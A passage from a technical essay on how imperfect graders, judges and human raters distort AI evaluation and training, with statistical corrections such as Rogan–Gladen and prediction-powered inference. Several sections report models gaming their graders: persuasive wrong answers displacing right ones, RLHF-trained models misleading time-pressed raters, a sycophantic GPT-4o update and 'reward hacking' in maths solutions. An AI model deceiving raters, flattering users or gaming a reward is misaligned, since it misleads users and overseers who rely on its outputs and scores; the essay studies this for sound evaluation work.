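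Other accounts of the same home study also have problems. In their 2019 paper, Liang and Chapa-Martell say it found that the Fitbit underestimated deep sleep, the opposite of what Stucky and colleagues report. Stucky and colleagues are probably right, since the Fitbit could hardly have recorded 40 minutes less deep sleep than a monitor that recorded only about 20. The editorial *The Case for Computational Health Science* calls Sleep Scope a "clinical gold standard" without mentioning how well it matches PSG.

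These mistakes don't affect Stucky and colleagues' main results, because they compared the Fitbit with PSG on the same nights. Comparing the last instrument in a chain directly with the first avoids the problem. The TILES-2018 model adds another link to the chain, and nobody has compared it with PSG on the TILES nights, which have no PSG recordings.

### Picking the highest score

Developers often train many versions of a model, or sample many answers to one prompt, and keep the one with the highest score. That score is usually high partly because the version or answer is good and partly because the instrument's errors happened to raise it.

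Suppose each candidate's score is its quality plus an error, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and have the same variance. On average, half of a candidate's lead over the mean score then comes from its quality. The table gives the winner's expected lead, in standard deviations of quality.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's quality with a perfect instrument |
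|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Choosing by score is still much better than choosing at random, which would give a lead of zero. But reporting the winning score as an estimate of quality overstates the lead by a factor of two.

Rescoring with the same judge exposes the winner's inflated score only if the errors are random. In that case, the winner of 100 will score about 1.8 the second time, down from 3.5. If the errors are systematic, perhaps because the judge gives the winner's style higher scores, the winner will score 3.5 again. New test prompts won't help if the judge favors the same style there. A second instrument whose errors are unrelated to the first's would give 1.8 on average, even if it were no more accurate.

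### When more selection lowers quality

In the table, more candidates always lead to a better winner. This result depends on the errors being normally distributed and unrelated to quality. Suppose instead that 1% of candidates use a trick, such as flattery, that raises their score by 10 and lowers their quality by 2.

| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|
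| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 6.6 | −0.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | −0.9 |

A group of ten candidates usually contains no flatterers, so the best ordinary candidate wins. A group of 1,000 contains about ten flatterers, and one of them nearly always wins. The score keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, so it can't be used to detect when quality starts to fall.

Optimizing for a proxy's score can eventually make results worse by the standard the proxy imitates, which is called *over-optimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) demonstrated this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using one large model in place of human raters. They trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, then used the smaller models to select answers or to train a model to produce them. As they optimized further, the smaller models' ratings of the answers kept rising, while the large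 model's ratings rose and then fell. Training the smaller models on more ratings reduced the problem. The large model's ratings were correct by definition, so the study shows what happens when an imitation is imperfect, but it doesn't measure how far human raters are from the target.

### Rewards that depend on the kind of answer

Reinforcement learning applies selection repeatedly. If a grader has a positive J and the same sensitivity and specificity for every answer, expected rewards follow the measured-score formula, so answers that are more likely to be right still earn more on average. The usual training method then subtracts the mean of the group's rewards and divides by their standard deviation, which doesn't change the ranking.

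Rad and colleagues work out how fast this process removes wrong answers. If *p* is the share of answers that are wrong, it changes at the rate

−η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every term except J is positive, which is why the outcome depends on the sign of J. The two kinds of grading error also slow training differently. If the grader never rejects a right answer, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where *t* is training time. If it sometimes does, the share shrinks only in proportion to 1/t.

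The ranking can fail when J varies with the kind of answer. Suppose a grader rewards 90% of right answers, 20% of obviously wrong ones and 95% of persuasive wrong ones. In a simplified version of training, each kind's share grows in proportion to its chance of a reward:

| Round | Right | Obviously wrong | Persuasive but wrong | Average reward | Grader's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
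| 5 | 97% | 0% | 3% | 0.90 | −0.04 |
| 50 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 18% | 0% | 82% | 0.94 | −0.05 |

Training first removes the obviously wrong answers, and accuracy rises to 97%. After that, the only wrong answers left are ones the grader rates above right answers, and these slowly displace the right answers. The grader never changes, but its J falls because J is an average over the answers being graded, and training has changed those answers. A developer who measured J only once, before training, would have found a good value, 0.69. Rad and colleagues note that a grader's error rates may drift during training, and that their equation gives only the direction at each moment.

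*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studied mistakes in real test suites and found that they did less damage than this. The share of wrong programs that passed fell slightly in one of the three model families. It stayed flat in the other two, and a run twice as long gave the same result. A flat share is a little worse than the theory predicts, probably because a test suite gives the same verdict every time, so a buggy program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one and neither displaces the other.

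### Human raters as the instrument

People who rate answers can also become less accurate as a model learns what they reward. Wen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings or on a model that predicts those ratings. The researchers gave people a few minutes to judge programs written for coding problems and answers to questions about long passages, then compared the judgments with known correct results.

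After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. If people recognized right answers as often as before, their J fell by the same amounts. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple checks people tried but failed more thorough ones. The raters were short of time, so experts with longer to check would probably have been harder to mislead. The models are also old now, and the result is mainly useful as a demonstration of the mechanism.

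A similar problem occurred in a product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update also included other changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

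OpenAI's standard evaluations had looked good before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured flattery and released the model anyway. The trial was weak evidence because, like the new reward, it relied largely on whether users liked the answers. The testers' unease was informative partly because it did not depend on user approval.

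### Answers that pass a check

Automatic checks often measure less than the developer wants to know, although flattery doesn't affect them. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, that had been trained in mathematics with rewards for correct final answers. On 146 competition problems, 80.1% of the final answers were right, but graduate students with competition experience judged only 39.7% of the solutions to be sound throughout. None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had a sound solution. Common faults included guessing a general rule from a few examples.

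If the target is a sound solution, these figures give the error rates of the final-answer check. There were 58 sound solutions and 88 unsound ones. The check accepts the 59 unsound solutions that reached the right answer, so its specificity is only 0.33. Sound solutions lead to the right answer, so its sensitivity should be close to 1, which makes J about 0.33. A positive J suggests that training on such rewards still helps.

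Guo and colleagues call the unsound solutions a sign of "reward hacking", meaning that the models learned to earn the reward without doing the intended work. The study doesn't establish this, because it doesn't compare the models with versions from before the reward training, which might have guessed just as often.

Code is usually checked with a test suite. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares tests with the judgment of the people who maintain the software. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model passes if its change to the code (a pull request, or PR) satisfies the project's tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between 2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each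 one.

The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. To measure that inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Some of that drop probably comes from the selection effect described above, since all 47 had already passed a review, some of them by luck. The maintainers also lacked their usual automatic checks, and a project's standards can change.

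METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. The models' test scores were 35 points higher than their maintainer scores before this adjustment and 24 points higher after it. The adjustment is reasonable if maintainers reject good AI-written code as often as good human-written code.

Nearly all the tests' errors were passes for changes that maintainers rejected. Maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. The changes they rejected despite a pass fell into two main groups. Some didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure. METR doesn't treat these results as the limit of what the models can do, because the models had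 one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise.

We'd expect the gap to widen if developers select models partly by their test results, but the evidence that it has is weak. Across all five models, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the tests'. With only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects the gap narrowed. The benchmark has also become less useful for tracking the gap. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes it as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have been trained on some of its material.

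### Training on a model's own labels

Errors can accumulate when one model labels the training data for the next. Suppose a model learns to estimate sleep from nights labelled by PSG, and its estimates are 2 minutes too long. A second model learns from the first one's labels and adds another 2 minutes, and so on. The result depends on what else goes into the training data. (The table assumes that each model learns the average bias of its labels and adds 2 minutes, and that each set of labels is the same size.)

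| Labels used to train each new model | Bias of the 10th model | Bias of the 100th model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's | 20 min | 200 min |
| The original PSG labels and those of every earlier model | 6 min | 10 min |
| The previous model's, plus 10% new PSG labels | 13 min | 20 min |
| The previous model's, plus 25% new PSG labels | 8 min | 8 min |

If a constant share *v* of the labels is verified, the bias never exceeds 2/*v* minutes. With 10% verified, that limit is 20 minutes, ten times the error of a single round. Keeping all the old data keeps the bias lower than verified labels do for a long time, but it sets no limit, and the bias continues to grow slowly.

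In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on text generated by the previous model. The text got worse with each generation, and rare content tended to disappear first, an effect known as *model collapse*. When the researchers kept 10% of the original articles in every round, the text got only slightly worse.

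Gerstgrasser and colleagues argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that most developers add generated data to what they have instead of replacing it. They prove for a simple regression model that random error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replaces old. If the data accumulates, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that of the first round, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … approaches that number. They also found no collapse in experiments with language models when data accumulated. The proof covers random error, which partly cancels as data builds up, but a bias that always points the same way doesn't cancel, so the second row of the table has no upper limit.

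These studies use human-written text as the reference for models that are meant to produce similar text. That doesn't make the text a source of verified answers. For example, adding more human essays to the training data won't correct a model that grades essays too generously.

### Training on a model's own verdicts

A model can also grade its own answers and train on the ones it prefers. Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this for three rounds in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, using Meta's Llama 2. Between the first round and the third, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, and its grading agreed slightly better with human rankings. The agreement with people is better evidence of real progress than the win rate, because GPT-4 judged the contests and judges at the time tended to favour long answers. The model's answers more than doubled in length over the same rounds.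 Three rounds are too few to show whether the gains would have continued.

Majority voting is a simpler way for a model to grade itself. The model answers each question many times and earns a reward whenever it gives its own most common answer. Suppose there are 100 questions. The model is right 60% of the time on 70 of them, and on the other 30 it is right 30% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Its accuracy starts at 51%. Training makes the most common answer to each question more common, so accuracy climbs towards 70% and then stops, with the model giving the same wrong answer every time to each of the other 30 questions.

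Training on its own verdicts has therefore helped the model, but it has also removed a warning sign. The model's answers to those 30 questions varied at the start, which showed that it was unsure, but by the end it gives the same answer every time it is asked any given question. Rad and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on majority votes or on their own confidence settled on a narrow range of answers. Their equations also predict some narrowing with a perfect grader, because the kind of right answer that is most common at the start displaces the others.

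Verified labels could correct the model's answers to the 30 questions, but only if the developer starts using them early enough. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only answers that the model sometimes gives. In the first round, the model gives the right answer in 30% of attempts, so rewarding those attempts would make it more common. After many rounds of majority voting, the model almost never gives the right answer to those questions, so there would be almost no right answers to reward. The developer would then have to show the model the right answers directly or go back to an earlier version.

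## Correcting scores with a small verified sample

A developer who can't afford expert checks on 10,000 answers can often afford 200. The developer can use those 200 to estimate how a judge's errors distort its score, then correct the score on the whole set. Two correction methods are common, and they fail in different circumstances.

### Inverting the measured-score formula

Solving the earlier measured-score formula for true accuracy gives

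corrected score = (measured score + specificity − 1) / J

This is the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The wristband example in the first section requires the same calculation.

The judge in the example by Lee and colleagues has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6. If it passes 60% of a model's answers, the corrected score is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.6, or 50%, which matches the earlier table of this judge's scores.

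Dividing by J also magnifies random error. At a J of 0.6, a chance increase of 3 points in the measured score raises the corrected score by 5. The variance (the square of the standard error) grows as 1/J², so it is about 11 times larger at a J of 0.3 than with a perfect judge, and 100 times larger at 0.1.

The judge's sensitivity and specificity are also only estimates. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance:

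variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here *p* is the measured score, θ the corrected score and *n* the number of answers the judge graded. The verified sample contains *m*₀ wrong answers and *m*₁ right ones. With 10,000 graded answers and 100 verified answers of each kind, the corrected 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 59%. The uncorrected interval, 59% to 61%, is narrower but excludes the true accuracy of 50%. Having the judge grade more answers would barely narrow the corrected interval, because the 200 verified answers account for 97% of the variance.

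The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend also adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure when estimating each error rate, so a judge that made no mistakes in a small sample isn't treated as perfect. In their simulations, the interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, which is the intended rate.

### How many answers to verify

In one of their examples, the same judge passes 30% of an unlimited number of answers. They say that about 200 verified answers then give an interval less than 0.1 wide. But their formula gives a width of 0.13 with 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and the width falls below 0.1 only at about 180 of each.

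The example is also unusually easy. This judge passes 30% of wrong answers, so a measured score of 30% corrects to zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. At a measured score of 60%, 200 verified answers give an interval about 0.18 wide, and narrowing it to 0.1 takes about 640 verified answers.

Verifying equal numbers of right and wrong answers isn't always best. Lee and colleagues suggest checking ten of each first, to get rough error rates, and then dividing the rest so that

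wrong answers / right answers ≈ (1/p − 1) × √(share of wrong answers accepted / share of right answers rejected)

For the measured score of 30%, the ratio is about 4, so 200 verified answers should include 160 wrong ones. This narrows the interval from 0.13 to 0.11. At 60%, the ratio is close to 1 and the gain is negligible. The rule is practical only for someone who already has labelled answers to choose from, because new answers have to be checked before anyone knows which are wrong.

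The developer could also ignore the judge and report the share of right answers in the verified sample. If the 200 answers are a random sample of the model's output, that share has a margin of error of ±6.9 points, narrower than the ±9.1 for the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which also uses the judge's scores.

Lee and colleagues show that when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction can beat the human labels alone only if both exceed about 0.85. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

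Correction can also damage a ranking that was already right. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots in 100 trials, each with a random 10% of the human labels as the verified sample. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, correction raised the share of trials with a perfect ranking from 0% to 37%. With GPT-4.1, it lowered the share from 86% to 46%, because the noise it added outweighed the bias it removed. When they verified 40% of the comparisons, correction raised the share for GPT-4.1 too, from 61% to 75%.

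### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity. It measures the judge's average error and subtracts it:

1. The judge grades all 10,000 of a model's answers and passes 63%.
2. Experts check a random 200 of them and find 100 right, or 50%.
3. The judge passed 120 of those 200, or 60%, which is 10 points too many.
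4. Subtracting 10 points from 63% gives a corrected score of 53%.

A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ:

corrected score = share right in the verified sample + λ × (judge's score on all answers − judge's score on the verified sample)

In this example, the judge's two scores differ by 3 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that setting λ to 1/J turns the formula into the Rogan–Gladen estimator, so all the methods can go in one table. The margins of error are for a model whose true accuracy is 50%.

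| Method | λ | Corrected score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified labels alone | 0 | 50.0% | ±6.9 points |
| PPI++ | 0.61 | 51.8% | ±5.5 points |
| PPI | 1 | 53.0% | ±6.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 55.0% | ±9.1 points |

The methods differ in how they treat the 3-point gap, which is due to chance because the 200 answers are a random sample. Part of it arose because the sample contained slightly too few right answers, and part because the judge happened to pass fewer of them. PPI++ sets λ to minimize the variance, which discounts the second part. A useless judge does almost no harm, because as J falls towards zero, so does λ, and the estimate relies more on the verified labels.

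Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge with a positive J, and that for right-or-wrong labels no standard method using the same data has a lower variance than PPI++. In their simulations with a J of 0.2, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++.

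Chen and colleagues also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other chatbots, using 10% of the human votes (41 to 49) as the verified sample. The judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. Rogan–Gladen gave 90% intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is nearly useless for a number between 0 and 1. PPI++ gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Chen and colleagues don't compare these with intervals from the verified votes alone. The textbook formula gives widths of about 0.23 to 0.26 for those votes, so the judges seem to have added no precision.

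*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for estimating in advance how many labels PPI will need. It warns that treating a judge's labels as verified leads to underestimating the required sample size.

### Reusing the verified sample for another model

PPI normally needs new verified labels for every model, but Rogan–Gladen appears not to. Suppose the 200 verified answers came from an old model that was right half the time, and the judge now passes 78% of a new model's answers. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, the new model is right 80% of the time. Rogan–Gladen gives that figure, while PPI gives 68% and PPI++ about 61%. The difference between the judge's scores for the two models reflects a real difference between them, so discounting it is a mistake.

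Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen because, in their simulations, it was the only method that stayed unbiased when the verified sample and the test set had different shares of right answers. But they gave the simulated judge the same error rates on both sets.

Fiedler tested whether real judges keep the same error rates from model to model. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro: 1,290 in maths, 717 in biology, 1,101 in law and 963 in engineering. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged whether each answer's reasoning led to the correct choice, without seeing the final letter. The benchmark's answer key supplied the verified labels. A random third of the questions formed the verified sample, and the rest formed the test set. Here is J for each judge and model, with 95% intervals in brackets:

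| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.397 (0.297 to 0.494) | 0.516 (0.418 to 0.612) | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Maths | Gemma 4 | 0.642 (0.551 to 0.728) | 0.671 (0.582 to 0.759) | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 (−0.056 to 0.247) | 0.382 (0.276 to 0.494) | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.181 (0.027 to 0.340) | 0.528 (0.415 to 0.639) | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |
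| Law | Mistral Large | 0.142 (0.059 to 0.222) | 0.184 (0.095 to 0.269) | −0.042 (−0.152 to 0.071) |
| Law | Gemma 4 | 0.393 (0.297 to 0.486) | 0.486 (0.399 to 0.573) | −0.094 (−0.212 to 0.026) |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.342 (0.237 to 0.442) | 0.446 (0.343 to 0.547) | −0.104 (−0.245 to 0.038) |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 | 0.366 (0.270 to 0.456) | 0.428 (0.332 to 0.524) | −0.062 (−0.176 to 0.047) |

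On biology, Mistral Large could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones, but it did much better on Qwen's. J was lower for Gemma 3 in all eight rows, although only the two biology differences are statistically significant. The judges' sensitivity and specificity show where the difference arose:

| Subject | Judge | Sensitivity, Gemma 3 | Sensitivity, Qwen 2.5 | Specificity, Gemma 3 | Specificity, Qwen 2.5 |
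|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.887 (0.852 to 0.920) | 0.947 (0.921 to 0.970) | 0.509 (0.415 to 0.602) | 0.569 (0.473 to 0.661) |
| Maths | Gemma 4 | 0.878 (0.841 to 0.913) | 0.919 (0.888 to 0.948) | 0.764 (0.680 to 0.843) | 0.752 (0.669 to 0.833) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.746 (0.684 to 0.806) | 0.988 (0.969 to 1.000) | 0.348 (0.211 to 0.488) | 0.395 (0.288 to 0.507) |
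| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.746 (0.684 to 0.806) | 0.975 (0.949 to 0.994) | 0.435 (0.293 to 0.581) | 0.553 (0.442 to 0.662) |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.862 (0.801 to 0.917) | 0.842 (0.777 to 0.903) | 0.279 (0.222 to 0.339) | 0.342 (0.282 to 0.401) |
| Law | Gemma 4 | 0.768 (0.697 to 0.837) | 0.850 (0.787 to 0.910) | 0.624 (0.560 to 0.687) | 0.637 (0.574 to 0.697) |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.705 (0.627 to 0.779) | 0.650 (0.562 to 0.733) | 0.637 (0.566 to 0.707) | 0.796 (0.740 to 0.851) |
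| Engineering | Gemma 4 | 0.475 (0.392 to 0.558) | 0.512 (0.423 to 0.600) | 0.891 (0.844 to 0.933) | 0.915 (0.876 to 0.951) |

The judges' sensitivity differed more between Gemma 3 and Qwen than their specificity did, although Fiedler emphasizes their low specificity on Gemma 3's biology answers. Both judges rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's right answers and almost none of Qwen's.

The next table gives the estimated lead of Gemma 3 over Qwen in percentage points. "Shared" means Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models. "Own" means each model had its own verified labels, which requires twice as many labels. The first PPI++ column uses as many labels in total as "shared", and the last column uses twice as many.

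| Subject | Judge | True lead | Uncorrected | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, own | PPI++ | PPI++, double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | −0.7 (−5.0 to 3.4) |
| Maths | Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to 7.2) | −0.8 (−8.3 to 6.0) | −0.4 (−4.4 to 3.7) |
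| Biology | Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | +14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | +14.2 (9.0 to 19.5) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) | +13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) | +13.3 (8.2 to 18.5) |
| Law | Mistral Large | +2.6 | +2.5 (−1.4 to 6.4) | +12.6 (−7.1 to 37.4) | −13.0 (−45.7 to 24.5) | +1.1 (−7.7 to 10.3) | +1.1 (−4.5 to 6.8) |
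| Law | Gemma 4 | +2.6 | −4.0 (−8.3 to 0.5) | −8.1 (−17.7 to 1.1) | −5.6 (−24.5 to 12.9) | +1.0 (−7.6 to 9.6) | +0.9 (−4.5 to 6.4) |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 (5.6 to 12.8) | +20.8 (12.2 to 31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to 12.2) | +4.4 (−4.9 to 13.3) | +4.7 (−1.0 to 10.2) |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 | +1.2 | +1.2 (−1.9 to 4.3) | +2.9 (−4.6 to 10.8) | +2.3 (−11.8 to 17.4) | +5.5 (−3.9 to 14.8) | +5.4 (−0.1 to 11.0) |

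Gemma 3 was 4.8 points better at biology, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind. When two models share error rates, the correction divides their measured difference by J, and −12.7 / 0.382 is about −33. The uncorrected scores already wrongly put Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and dividing by a positive J can't change a sign. The shared calibration therefore made the incorrect gap 2.6 times as large, but it didn't cause the sign reversal that Fiedler attributes to it.

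Across the eight comparisons, the interval from the shared correction missed the true lead six times, as often as the uncorrected interval did. The misses include both maths rows, even though neither showed a significant difference in J. PPI++ with the same number of labels missed once, in biology. With a J near zero, PPI++ relies mostly on the verified sample's average, and Gemma 3 probably did unusually well by chance on those 239 biology questions.

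The accuracy estimates for each model, in percent, show how far the errors in a comparison can cancel:

| Subject | Judge | Model | True | Uncorrected | Rogan–Gladen, shared | Rogan–Gladen, own | PPI++ | PPI++, double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | Gemma 3 | 73.8 | 77.6 (74.9 to 80.2) | 66.8 (57.1 to 74.5) | 72.0 (58.9 to 82.6) | 74.2 (67.7 to 80.4) | 74.2 (70.2 to 78.1) |
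| Maths | Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 | 73.5 | 82.2 (79.8 to 84.5) | 75.6 (67.8 to 82.5) | 75.6 (67.8 to 82.5) | 75.2 (69.5 to 80.7) | 74.9 (71.2 to 78.5) |
| Maths | Gemma 4 | Gemma 3 | 73.8 | 71.0 (67.9 to 74.1) | 69.0 (61.8 to 75.3) | 73.9 (66.6 to 80.8) | 74.1 (68.3 to 79.9) | 74.3 (70.7 to 77.9) |
| Maths | Gemma 4 | Qwen 2.5 | 73.5 | 74.9 (72.0 to 77.7) | 74.7 (68.1 to 80.8) | 74.7 (68.1 to 80.8) | 75.0 (69.4 to 80.5) | 74.7 (71.2 to 78.1) |
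| Biology | Mistral Large | Gemma 3 | 76.6 | 69.9 (65.9 to 74.0) | 24.4 (0 to 44.4) | 57.5 (0 to 100) | 80.7 (71.7 to 89.0) | 80.6 (75.5 to 85.5) |
| Biology | Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 | 71.8 | 82.6 (79.5 to 85.7) | 57.7 (38.1 to 70.0) | 57.7 (38.1 to 70.0) | 65.8 (57.3 to 74.3) | 66.5 (61.1 to 71.5) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | Gemma 3 | 76.6 | 66.7 (62.3 to 71.1) | 41.7 (23.5 to 54.6) | 57.0 (0 to 100) | 80.5 (71.5 to 88.6) | 80.4 (75.2 to 85.3) |
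| Biology | Gemma 4 | Qwen 2.5 | 71.8 | 78.2 (74.5 to 81.8) | 63.4 (50.8 to 73.0) | 63.4 (50.8 to 73.0) | 66.9 (58.6 to 75.0) | 67.1 (61.9 to 72.0) |
| Law | Mistral Large | Gemma 3 | 33.4 | 72.3 (69.4 to 75.2) | 35.1 (0 to 65.0) | 1.9 (0 to 37.8) | 36.7 (29.2 to 44.8) | 37.0 (32.2 to 42.1) |
| Law | Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 | 30.8 | 69.8 (66.9 to 72.8) | 21.6 (0 to 50.3) | 21.6 (0 to 50.3) | 35.6 (28.1 to 43.4) | 35.9 (31.0 to 40.8) |
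| Law | Gemma 4 | Gemma 3 | 33.4 | 48.0 (44.3 to 51.5) | 23.8 (10.2 to 35.8) | 26.3 (8.9 to 41.4) | 36.1 (28.9 to 43.8) | 36.5 (32.0 to 41.3) |
| Law | Gemma 4 | Qwen 2.5 | 30.8 | 51.9 (48.2 to 55.6) | 31.9 (19.0 to 43.7) | 31.9 (19.0 to 43.7) | 35.2 (28.3 to 42.3) | 35.7 (31.1 to 40.1) |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | Gemma 3 | 39.3 | 47.6 (44.3 to 51.0) | 61.0 (47.4 to 78.1) | 33.1 (12.8 to 51.2) | 42.7 (33.0 to 51.5) | 42.5 (37.3 to 47.6) |
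| Engineering | Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 | 38.0 | 38.3 (35.1 to 41.7) | 40.2 (27.5 to 54.1) | 40.2 (27.5 to 54.1) | 38.2 (30.4 to 46.4) | 37.7 (32.8 to 42.8) |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 | Gemma 3 | 39.1 | 24.2 (20.8 to 27.6) | 36.7 (25.3 to 50.6) | 36.4 (21.9 to 52.1) | 42.9 (32.8 to 52.1) | 42.4 (37.3 to 47.5) |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 | Qwen 2.5 | 37.9 | 23.0 (19.7 to 26.2) | 33.8 (22.6 to 47.1) | 33.8 (22.6 to 47.1) | 37.3 (29.8 to 45.2) | 36.9 (32.1 to 42.0) |

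In law, for example, Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points, so its uncorrected estimate of one model's lead over the other was almost exactly right.

Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, and the difference between them, before sharing any calibration. This requires verified answers from every model, so it brings back much of the work that sharing was meant to avoid.

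*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a similar check. It fits a curve that converts a judge's scores into expected true scores, then tests on each new model whether the average remaining error is zero. The curve passed this test on three other systems but overestimated scores by 0.31 on one that the researchers had designed to be unhelpful. GPT-5 supplied the "true" scores, so the experiment tests whether one judge's scores can predict another's.

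If the error rates differ for a known reason, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting short and long answers separately and combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows error rates to vary between groups of answers. Either way, each group needs enough verified answers of its own.

### The most a judge can save

Even with ideal verified labels, a judge's contribution has a limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, express it through ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited judged answers, the best correction makes each verified label worth

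1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. For a judge with known error rates, ρ² is J² × θ(1 − θ) / p(1 − p). The judge in the hand-worked example has a ρ² of 0.375, so each verified label is worth 1.6, and 200 do the work of 320.

Their main result is that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. The judge can then at best halve the number of verified labels needed.

For example, suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 answers and the judge's verdicts are also right on 90. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and makes its 10 mistakes by rejecting right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, ρ² is 0.44, and each label is as informative as 1.8 labels would be without the judge. In the worst case, the judge makes its 10 mistakes by accepting every wrong answer. It then accepts everything, so its verdicts don't reduce the number of labels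 needed, even though they match the truth 90% of the time.

Rogan–Gladen does worse under the same conditions. With a random verified sample, the formulas above imply that it makes each verified label worth ρ²/(1 − ρ²). This is at most 1 when ρ² is at most one half, so Rogan–Gladen can't do better than using the verified labels alone.

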